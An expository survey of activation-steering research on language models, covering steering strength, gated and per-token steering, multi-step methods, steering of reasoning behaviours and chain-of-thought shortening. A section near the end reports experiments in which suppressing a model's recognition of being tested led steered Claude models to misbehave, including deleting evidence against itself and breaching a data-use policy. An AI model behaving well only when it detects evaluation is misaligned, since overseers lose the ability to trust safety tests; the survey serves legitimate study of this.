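The equivalence between a constant steering vector and a change of bias, which Li and colleagues pointed out, follows from regrouping a sum. For a layer with input x, weight matrix W and bias b, the steered output is

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding a constant steering vector to every token is equivalent to permanently changing a bias, so it shifts a comma as much as the first word of an answer. The equivalence doesn't hold for the many steering methods that leave the prompt alone, because a changed bias would affect the prompt too.

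Removal subtracts an amount that depends on h, so an operator could not build it into the biases. They could build it into the weights, because removal has the same effect as multiplying h by a fixed matrix. Rotation to a fixed angle is not linear, so neither kind of edit reproduces it.

### Steering strength

In the example, adding αv to (1, 2) turns it by 6 degrees at strength 0.1, 45 degrees at strength 1 and 84 degrees at strength 10. The 6-degree turn is probably too small to affect the text. At strength 10, the added vector is much larger than everything else in the hidden state. The states (1, 2) and (2, 1) start 37 degrees apart, but adding 10v to both leaves them only about 1 degree apart. Later layers then receive nearly the same input whatever the token was, so the model repeats itself or writes nonsense.

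Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, observed this limit in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. As they multiplied one coordinate of an attention head's output by increasing factors, up to 100,000, the model's next-token probabilities converged on a fixed distribution. Different coordinates led to different distributions.

At ordinary strengths, steering harder tends to increase both the intended effect and the damage. Yang and colleagues found this for most of the adjustable methods they tested on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. Very weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector cancelled or reversed these gains, which suggests that they came from the particular direction rather than from just any small disturbance.

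The usable range also depends on the model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used strengths of 20–23 for Falcon-7B, 13–16 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4–6 for LLaMA3.1-8B and 3–4 for Mistral-7B when comparing steering methods. Within one model, the norm of the hidden states grows from layer to layer, so adding the same αv rotates a late state less than an early one.

Researchers therefore usually search for α. One way is to first set a target for how coherent the text must remain, such as 80 out of 100 as rated by an LLM judge. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) start with a range from 0 to 10 and try the midpoint. If the text scores above the target, they continue with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. They then compare how strongly each method produces the behaviour at equal coherence.

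### Steering only some inputs

A gate decides from the hidden state whether to steer, or how much:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

If the gate g(h) is 0, steering leaves the state unchanged. Conditional refusal methods use gates so that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

The right condition for applying the rotation depends on the purpose. Vu and Nguyen's adaptive variant rotates only states that already point towards the feature, which makes sense for suppression, since a state without the feature has nothing to suppress. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), *Spherical Steering* compares the hidden state with v and −v, and rotates it towards v only if it sufficiently favours −v, so a model that is already behaving as intended keeps its own hidden states. Any gate adds a second way to fail, because even a good vector has no effect on inputs that the gate wrongly leaves unsteered.

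### Steering a few coordinates

A steering vector normally changes all of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. Feng and colleagues argue that most of these changes are useless or harmful. Their starting point is that a matrix product is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

Wx = x₁ × (column 1) + x₂ × (column 2) + …

Changing one coordinate x_i therefore changes only how much of one column the layer adds to its output, and each column promotes its own set of tokens.

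One experiment steered a single attention head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Two existing methods that steer the whole head, which has 128 coordinates, reached 71.6% and 73.7%. Steering coordinate 84 alone reached 74.5%, and steering four helpful coordinates together scored higher than that. Adding two harmful coordinates to those four lowered the score.

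Steering coordinate 84 only slightly outperforms the better whole-head method, and this coordinate was the best of about 32 sampled, so luck may explain part of the difference. On an example question whose answer was "yes", steering this coordinate promoted "yes" and suppressed "no", so some of the gain might come from a general bias towards "yes".

Their method, AUSteer, chooses coordinates by counting. Given pairs of good and bad answers, it finds the share of pairs in which the coordinate is higher for the good answer and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is the coordinate's score. Counting makes layers comparable even though activations grow with depth. AUSteer then steers at most 100 top-scoring coordinates across the model:

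x_i′ = x_i + γ_i x_i

The factor γ_i is α times the score, with a minus sign if the coordinate is usually lower for good answers. For example, if a coordinate is higher for the good answer in 90% of pairs and α is 0.5, then γ_i is 0.45, and a value of 2 becomes 2.9.

The rule multiplies each value, so the size of the change depends on the input, and a value near zero hardly moves. The rule also moves a value of −2 down to −2.9, even though good answers tend to have higher values here. In Feng and colleagues' own tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing, AUSteer beat methods that steer whole blocks.

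### Prompts as token-by-token steering

Heyman and Vandeputte approach the problem from the other end and ask what a successful prompt does to the hidden states. Suppose a user gives an opinion about holidays, and an added instruction makes the model reply with flattery. They run the model on that same reply twice, once after the full prompt and once after the user's message alone. The words of the reply are identical, so any difference between the two hidden states of a token comes from the instruction. For token i,

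h_i (with instruction) = h_i (without instruction) + Δ_i

This is true by definition, so any prompt can be written as activation steering with a separate vector Δ_i for each token. The question is whether something simpler can replace these vectors. A constant αv can do so only under two assumptions:

- All the Δ_i point in one direction.
- They all have the same length.

The first assumption is plausible if the linear representation hypothesis holds for the behaviour, but the second is false in the models they studied. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' hidden states strongly and others hardly at all. The changes were larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become more or less flattering. The effect was similarly uneven for other traits and models. A constant vector therefore imitates a prompt poorly, because it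 adds the same change in the middle of a word as at the start of a sentence.

Their replacement, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the single direction but calculates a strength for each token from its hidden state:

h_i′ = h_i + α λ(h_i) v, where λ(h) = ReLU(h·w + b)

If h·w + b is −0.3, λ is zero and the token's hidden state doesn't change, whereas if it is 1.5, the method adds 1.5αv to the hidden state. Heyman and Vandeputte expect this to work because information from the instruction can reach a reply token only through attention, and how much reaches it depends on a dot product between a vector computed from the token's hidden state and one computed from the instruction. The learned w can replace the vector computed from the instruction.

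Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered hidden states match those of the prompted model:

loss = average of ‖h_i (PSR) − h_i (with instruction)‖²

S-PSR steers one layer and sums this error over that layer and all later ones. A-PSR steers every layer, with a separate v, w and b for each. For the personality traits, the model itself writes the training replies, and a judge discards those that are incoherent or lack the trait before training, so PSR imitates only prompts that worked. An alternative objective makes the prompted reply more likely without using the hidden states.

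A-PSR reproduced the effect of the sycophancy instruction very closely in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From layer 10 onwards, its hidden states were nearer to the prompted model's than those produced by paraphrases of the instruction were.

However, a constant vector at layer 16 made that layer less like the prompted model than no steering did, but made later layers more like it. By layer 26, the changes had begun to vary in strength across tokens as they do with the prompt. The rest of the network can apparently redistribute a uniform change to the tokens where it matters. This fits the results of personality trait tests, in which token-specific strengths helped a lot when steering one layer but made little difference when steering all of them.

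PSR is a rank-1 method, meaning that at each layer all its changes are multiples of one vector. This failed on parts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or answering in JSON. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the error, so no single direction could reproduce the prompt's effect.

Four models from the Phi-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral families followed 22–48% of the format instructions when steered with S-PSR trained to match the prompt's hidden states, and 62–86% when prompted. Training S-PSR on the likelihood of the reply raised the steered models' rate to 55–66%. Matching the prompt's hidden states therefore hurts performance when one direction can't express them.

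Some of the shortfall occurs because five of the 12 format types take an argument, such as the number of sections to include, which a single vector per type can't specify. Without those five types, S-PSR trained on likelihood beat prompting on two of the four models, and A-PSR did on three.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They gave a model the same texts or images with two different prompts, such as one asking for the topic of a story and one asking for its emotion. They then looked for a single mathematical map that turns the first set of hidden states into the second. They tested OPT-2.7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and three models that also take images.

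Adding one constant vector explained the largest share of the change, and inserting the shifted states into the model moved its answers towards the second prompt. But a constant shift can't change the distances between hidden states, so it can't regroup stories by emotion if the model had grouped them by topic. An affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a full matrix before adding a vector, was needed to nearly recover the grouping by emotion. A more flexible nonlinear map added little.

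Their maps cover only the last token of the prompt, so they don't test PSR's claim about steering strengths during the reply. The maps do suggest that prompts change hidden states along many directions at once, which fits the failures on IFEval. Heyman and Vandeputte propose extending PSR to several directions per layer.

### Steering in several steps

Every method so far changes the hidden state in one jump at each layer. An alternative is to take a small step, work out the best direction again from the new position, and repeat:

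h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) × f(h_k)

Here N is the number of steps and T acts as the steering strength. As N grows, the path approaches the solution of a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h). If f always returns the same vector v, the steps add up to h + Tv, which is ordinary steering. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed this view in *ODESteer* because they saw too much reliance on one-step steering. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) reviews it.

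ODESteer learns a barrier function, an idea from control theory. In steering, this function is a score that is high for desirable hidden states and low for undesirable ones. The method moves a hidden state in steps, each following the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Because the function is nonlinear, this direction differs between hidden states and changes as a state moves. Zhao and colleagues report improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7% on TruthfulQA and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic text.

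ODESteer needs examples and a new function for each behaviour. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, which instead trains one network for all concepts, as HyperSteer does. In FLAS, the direction of each step depends on a written description of the concept, the time elapsed, the token's current hidden state and the states of earlier tokens. The network has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B-IT and 255 million for the 9B model. During training, it takes three steps with a random T between 0.5 and 2, and is trained to raise the probability of sample responses that contain the concept. *UniSteer* (2026) is another text-guided method of this kind.

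Jin and colleagues tested different numbers of steps on Gemma-2-2B-IT, using concepts absent from the training data. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 1.015 |
| 5 | 1.011 |
| 10 | 1.020 |

In the 10-step version, the paths were clearly curved at T = 2 and above. The late steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), but not in the direction of the early steps (below 0.25). The direction of the total change also varied between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 1 for a constant vector.

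Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step and token-specific changes. The evidence for varying the change between tokens fits Heyman and Vandeputte's findings. The evidence for curves is weaker, because a single step of the right size and direction can reach the same endpoint as any curved path. The table shows that this network learns better changes when it can build them up over several steps, but a different one-step network might do equally well. One step achieves more than 80% of the best score.

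FLAS also tolerates high strengths better than the methods Jin and colleagues compared it with. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, mean-difference vectors, ReFT-r1 and a third method all collapsed as strength rose, while FLAS kept its relevance and fluency high up to T = 4, twice the largest value used in training. On the 2B model, the concept score rose to 1.33 out of 2 at T = 4, but fluency fell to about 0.85. FLAS also takes more compute than a fixed vector because its extra network processes every token three times.

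## Can steering turn a particular reasoning behaviour up or down?

Steering can increase or decrease how often a reasoning model backtracks, expresses uncertainty or tests examples. It is harder to show that steering changes the reasoning itself, and not just how often the model writes "wait". Most of the experiments use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but Anthropic has steered one of its commercial models to suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

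### Backtracking, uncertainty and example testing

DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate the reasoning of its large model R1. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) read 100 reasoning chains from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o to find behaviours worth steering in these smaller models. They distinguished six: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. In one chain, R1 works on a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). They classed "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty.

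On 100 tasks, five of the distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. They also spent a larger share of those sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing. Restating the task and deduction took up similar shares in both groups, so Venhoff and colleagues built steering vectors only for the other four behaviours:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models worked on them, writing up to 1,000 tokens per task.
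2. GPT-4o split each reasoning chain into passages and labelled each passage with a behaviour.
3. For each behaviour and layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the matching passages, using up to ten tokens per passage and including the token just before it. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
4. They rescaled each vector to the length of an average hidden state.

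Including the token just before a passage fits Ye and colleagues' later finding about where the best vectors come from.

To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues needed to know where each vector had the most influence on the output. The direct method is activation patching, in which researchers change a hidden state at one layer, run the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change. That takes a separate run for every layer and passage. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

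change in L ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

L is a measure of the model's next-token prediction, u is the candidate vector, and the gradient ∂L/∂h is the rate at which L changes with each number in the hidden state. If u is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A single backward pass gives the gradients at every layer, so the method needs much less computation.

Venhoff and colleagues averaged the size of this estimate over all passages and used the layer with the highest average, ignoring early layers where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in the distilled Llama-8B, layers 15 to 18 in Qwen-1.5B, and layers 24 to 29 in Qwen-14B. The averages are a rough guide, because the estimate is only accurate for small changes and a vector as long as an average hidden state makes a large change.

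They then steered these three models on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. In a published example, steering Qwen-14B with the knowledge vector made it recall more facts about a deck of cards, including that it has four suits of 13 cards each, before calculating the probability of drawing two hearts.

The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, so steering one behaviour may also affect the other. The other vectors mostly pointed in different directions.

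The study did not test whether steering changed the number of correct answers or whether a prompt asking for more backtracking would have worked as well. It also relied on GPT-4o's labels, which were sometimes wrong. All three models had learned to reason by imitation, so the results may not hold for models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

### A backtracking vector from the base model

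Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated whether reasoning training creates the backtracking direction or uses one that already exists (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025). They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write reasoning traces for 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences that backtracked. They then ran the same traces through the DeepSeek model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a mean-difference vector from each model's activations.

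The hidden states came from shortly before the backtracking. At layer 10, the best window was about 13 to 8 tokens before it, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window worked better than those from the backtracking itself.

The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they probably represent much the same thing. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that reasoning training connects to backtracking.

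To check that the effect was specific to this direction, they also tried:

- adding the average hidden state
- adding random noise
- making each hidden state longer
- adding vectors for deduction and for restating the task.

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, but random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, and the text seemed to stay coherent. Some of the backtracking may therefore be a general response to disturbance.

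### Does the vector just promote the word "wait"?

A vector could produce backtracking merely by raising the score of the word "wait". The model would then write "wait" more often and continue with the kind of text that usually follows it.

Ward and colleagues tested whether steering vectors directly promote tokens containing "wait" or "but". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector to score how much it promotes each token, and averaged the scores over all tokens containing either word. The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably promote these tokens. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

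This rules out a direct boost to the score for "wait", but the vector could still raise that score indirectly, through the layers after layer 10, without changing the reasoning in any deeper way.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting how many of the model's words were "wait" or "hmm", which makes this harder to settle. GPT-4o classed 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking when the model was unsteered, but only 48% at steering strength 12. Ward and colleagues themselves judged about 83% of the sentences found by keyword to be real backtracking. The vector therefore seems to cause real changes of approach, but the word count probably exaggerates the increase at high strengths. The count would also miss a base model that changed its approach without using either word.

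The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking, because it is present in much of the reasoning model's ordinary text and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Steering with it works only at moderate strengths or above. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

### Steering one strategy at a time

A passage of reasoning often combines several behaviours, so a mean-difference vector for one may include parts of others. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by steering with single SAE features. They targeted five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, checking a result another way, and exploring a hypothesis.

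The SAE-Steering method chooses a feature in two stages. The SAE has 65,536 features, too many to test individually, so the first stage uses the output matrix to find the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. It keeps a feature if at least two of these tokens are keywords for a strategy and the feature promotes them strongly enough. This left 143 features for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

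The second stage tests each remaining feature by steering with it on 50 partial solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model continues each solution for 512 tokens with steering and 512 without, and GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows more of the strategy. The feature that succeeds most often becomes the steering vector.

Fang and colleagues used 200 responses to newer AIME problems and 200 responses to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for the final test. Three LLM judges voted on each pair of texts. The table gives the share of cases in which the steered text showed more of the target strategy.

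| Method | Five strategies, AIME | Five strategies, GPQA | Backtracking, AIME (Llama) | Backtracking, AIME (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising keyword scores | 41% | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| Inserting an instruction mid-reasoning | 43% | 51% | 21% | 12% |
| Mean-difference vector | 62% | 72% | 67% | 55% |
| SAE-Steering | 76% | 87% | 69% | 78% |

SAE-Steering beat the mean-difference vector by about 15 percentage points on average, but for backtracking on Llama, its lead on AIME was only 2 points. The inserted instruction was especially poor at causing backtracking. These scores measure how often steering had a visible effect, not how large the effect was.

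The first stage resembles the output score of Arad and colleagues, since both are based on what a feature promotes rather than when it is active. It outperformed an existing method that picks the features most active on reasoning keywords. On Llama, 61% of the features it kept controlled a strategy, compared with 33% for the older method. On Qwen, the figures were 52% and 27%.

Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords. In one example, the model was testing values of m to find a number with certain prime factors. Raising the score of words such as "another" made it write "another value" and keep testing. With SAE-Steering, it looked for a different approach.

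However, their main experiments steered the last layer, where no attention or feed-forward block remains to process the vector, so the vector can only change the scores of the next tokens. Its advantage must come from promoting and suppressing a better-chosen set of tokens, which affects the reasoning as the model continues from its own text. In Qwen3-8B, features from layers after 20 also worked well, so the method does not depend on the last layer.

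They also used steering to correct mistakes. After the model gave a wrong answer, they added the word "wait" to make it continue and steered it towards a strategy chosen by a separately trained classifier. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, this corrected 33% of Llama's wrong answers, compared with 21% with "wait" alone. On AIME 2025, the figures were 6% and 1%.

Steering corrected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers than "wait" alone, averaged over two models and three datasets. Fang and colleagues describe this as a 7% improvement in accuracy, but the test included only answers that were initially wrong. In normal use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and the same steering might make some right answers wrong.

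Subtracting the features reduced how often the strategies appeared by 30% in a preliminary test.

### Acting on a predicted behaviour

Vectors taken from before a behaviour can steer it, which suggests that a model's hidden states contain information about what it will do next. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how well they could predict a model's future behaviour. They studied six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a text, but not backtracking. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B.

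The researchers sampled ten continuations after every sentence of a response and counted how many ended in the behaviour. Small differences in wording sometimes changed this count a lot. In one example, the model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when the response began "Okay, so I need to", but in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to".

Kortukov and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were much worse at predicting it from early reasoning. They conclude that models represent a coming behaviour differently from one already in the text.

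Future Probe Controlled Generation controls a behaviour without changing any hidden state. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a probe estimates how likely each is to lead to the behaviour. The method keeps the candidate with the highest estimate to encourage the behaviour, or the lowest to suppress it, and repeats the process. Because it works by selecting text, it is not activation steering in the usual sense. It also takes more compute, because the model writes sentences that the method discards.

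With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the new method reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.2% to 29.0%, or raised it to 89.5%. Ordinary activation steering achieved similar control on this model but made the text less natural, raising perplexity in 9 of 12 settings, compared with 1 of 12 for the new method. Results were more mixed on larger models. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger than the new method for three behaviours but broke almost every output for the other three. Activation steering was also usually stronger on QwQ-32B.

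The comparison may understate what activation steering can do. Kortukov and colleagues built their steering vectors by averaging over the tokens of final answers, and Ye and colleagues got some of their worst results from a similar source. A vector taken from just before the decision might have done better. The new method also caused damage, as 18% of gpt-oss-20b's outputs broke the required format when the method increased wealth-seeking answers.

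### Editing a description of the hidden state

In *VERS*, Ihor Vitenko used words to specify the change to a model's reasoning. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one network turns a hidden state into a written description and a second network turns the description back into a hidden state. Vitenko trained the autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B.

The source for the vector was a correct solution to one AIME problem. It contained 35 paragraph breaks at which the next paragraph began with a sign of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, the first network described the hidden state, ending with a prediction of what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one in which the solution simply continued, then converted both descriptions into hidden states and subtracted:

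δ = state from edited description − state from original description

Scaling each δ to length 1, averaging them and scaling the result to length 1 gave a direction N that points away from doubt. During reasoning, the method adds N at paragraph breaks in proportion to the length of the hidden state:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

Vitenko first tested whether a single edit had the effect described in its text. Vitenko added the edit's vector at a low strength (α = 0.25) at 200 paragraph breaks before ordinary paragraphs and 200 before paragraphs that began with "Wait", then counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

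| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits worked in the intended direction. Over whole solutions, adding N at full strength removed about 89% of doubtful paragraphs on MATH-500 and also shortened the reasoning. Subtracting N at α = 0.25 raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2, with no clear change in accuracy. At α = 1, the model often kept producing doubtful paragraphs until it reached the token limit. This happened in 55% of outputs, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points.

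A second direction, built from edits that predicted doubt, did not increase doubt over whole solutions. This may be because all 35 hidden states came from just before the model was going to express doubt anyway, so the edits could add little.

The direction also worked in larger models. Vitenko fitted linear maps between the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B and those of three larger Qwen3 models, and used them to convert N. With a strength tuned for each model, the converted vector reduced doubtful paragraphs by 88–92% in all three, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters.

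These results may not depend on the written descriptions. In a smaller test, an ordinary mean-difference vector removed 91% of doubtful paragraphs, compared with 90% for N, although N shortened the reasoning more. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten descriptions would work as well as those generated from real hidden states.

The measure of doubt depends on English words, as does Ward and colleagues' word count. At full steering strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 37% of its solutions to difficult problems, and the count misses any doubts expressed in Chinese.

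Steering along N also fails to distinguish useful from useless doubt. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 1.8% of episodes of doubt changed a wrong answer into a right one, while in 41% the answer was right both before and after. Directions built from these two kinds of episode were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98–0.99.

A probe predicted useful checks fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But Vitenko found that switching off steering wherever the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random. N therefore controls doubt in general.

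### Steering a model's recognition of tests

AI models sometimes recognise that a situation is a test and write this in their reasoning. If they behave well only because they recognise it, safety tests will give misleading results. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the recognition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the model's safety testing, reports such an experiment.

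Anthropic used 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the hidden states of two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand until the behaviour changed without the text breaking down, and excluded garbled responses.

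The main test had 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. All 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Most vectors produced misbehaviour in 0–5% of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8–9%. Ten random SAE features of the same length reduced the remarks by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model's activations.

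Results differed between tests:

| Test | Remarks about being tested, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly, but not only, because it recognises tests. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to the same steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

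In a separate experiment, another AI model held longer conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Steering with several vectors again increased misbehaviour. In one case, the steered model trained a content filter on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that doing so violated the policy. The increase came mostly from the model following harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

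These results have two other possible explanations. Steering may have made the model worse at reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Or the vectors may have contained something related to ethics as well as recognition of tests. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

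According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, suppressing similar vectors in that later model made it more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that recognising tests had only modest effects on its behaviour.

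A model can also recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a search for such cases with a natural language autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Vitenko used. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's hidden states repeatedly referred to scoring and evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies had mentioned a grader. This part of the work read the hidden states but did not steer them.

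Outside researchers cannot repeat the steering experiments on Claude because its weights are private. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead applies mean-difference steering to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether the models mention being tested.

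## Can steering shorten a model's reasoning without costing correct answers?

Steering can often shorten a reasoning model's chain of thought by a fifth or more, with barely any change in accuracy on easy mathematics. On hard questions, accuracy tends to fall slightly in careful tests. Many of the headline reductions in length are the best result from one model on one test. Almost all the evidence comes from DeepSeek's distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen and QwQ models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

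### Overthinking

A reasoning model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has settled on the right answer. In an example from *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025), QwQ-32B looked for two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. It found 16 and 18, then repeated the multiplication several times, factored the equation and listed smaller pairs such as 10 and 12. The response took 1,761 tokens without steering and 788 with it, and the steered model still checked its answer in two ways.

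Long reasoning takes time and computing power, and it often accompanies wrong answers. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's right and wrong answers to MATH-500 problems of the same difficulty level. The wrong answers had more paragraphs, mainly because the model rechecked its work and changed its approach more often. This doesn't show that rechecking causes mistakes, since a model may also recheck more when it is stuck.

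### Length is predictable before the reasoning starts

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's hidden state just before it starts reasoning predicts how long it will reason. They tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They used linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. On new problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in a range of models, and later layers gave better predictions.

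The hidden state might only reflect how hard the problem looks, so Sheng and colleagues also tested whether changing the state changes the length of the reasoning. They subtracted the average state for level 1 problems from the average for each of the other four levels. The four resulting vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99, and harder levels gave longer vectors. Some of the similarity may come from subtracting the same level 1 average each time.

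They then steered with the average of the four vectors, at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning, while the final answer stayed the same length. Subtracting the vector raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, and adding it lowered that score. The vector affected this marker far more than it affected random tokens.

Shortening the reasoning in this way generally lowered accuracy. But on easy questions (level 1 problems from MATH-500 and general-knowledge questions from MMLU), the models could reason much less and score about the same. Sheng and colleagues suggest that models misjudge how much reasoning such questions need.

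Models also seem to represent how far along they are in their reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, describes a study that found a signal of this progress and used it to build a "Thinking Progress Vector" for controlling reasoning length.

### Vectors for shorter reasoning

A vector that makes the model stop sooner may cut useful steps along with useless ones. SEAL instead targets rechecking and changes of approach. Each model solved 1,000 MATH training problems, and Chen and colleagues sorted the paragraphs of its reasoning by keyword:

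- **Reflection** begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure".
- **Transition** begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach".
- **Execution** is everything else, which is mostly the ordinary work of solving the problem.

The steering vector comes from the hidden states at paragraph breaks, and the method adds it only at those breaks:

v = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

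On MATH-500, SEAL shortened the 1.5B model's responses from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 78.0%. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.4% with 21% fewer tokens. The same vectors also shortened responses on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

These results used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. With random sampling, which DeepSeek recommends for these models, the unsteered 1.5B model already scored 79.9%, and SEAL raised this to 81.6%. The accuracy gain fell from 11 points to 1.7, while the token saving only fell from 30% to 26%. The accuracy gain was likely larger with greedy decoding because it traps small models in loops of rechecking, which steering breaks.

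Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram compared whole solutions instead of paragraphs. For each of 50 problems, they paired the model's own wordy solution with a short one from GPT-4o, written mostly in mathematical notation. They took the hidden state at the last token of each solution, averaged the differences between the pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token the model generated. Because the short solutions came from GPT-4o, the vector may reflect some of that model's style as well as brevity.

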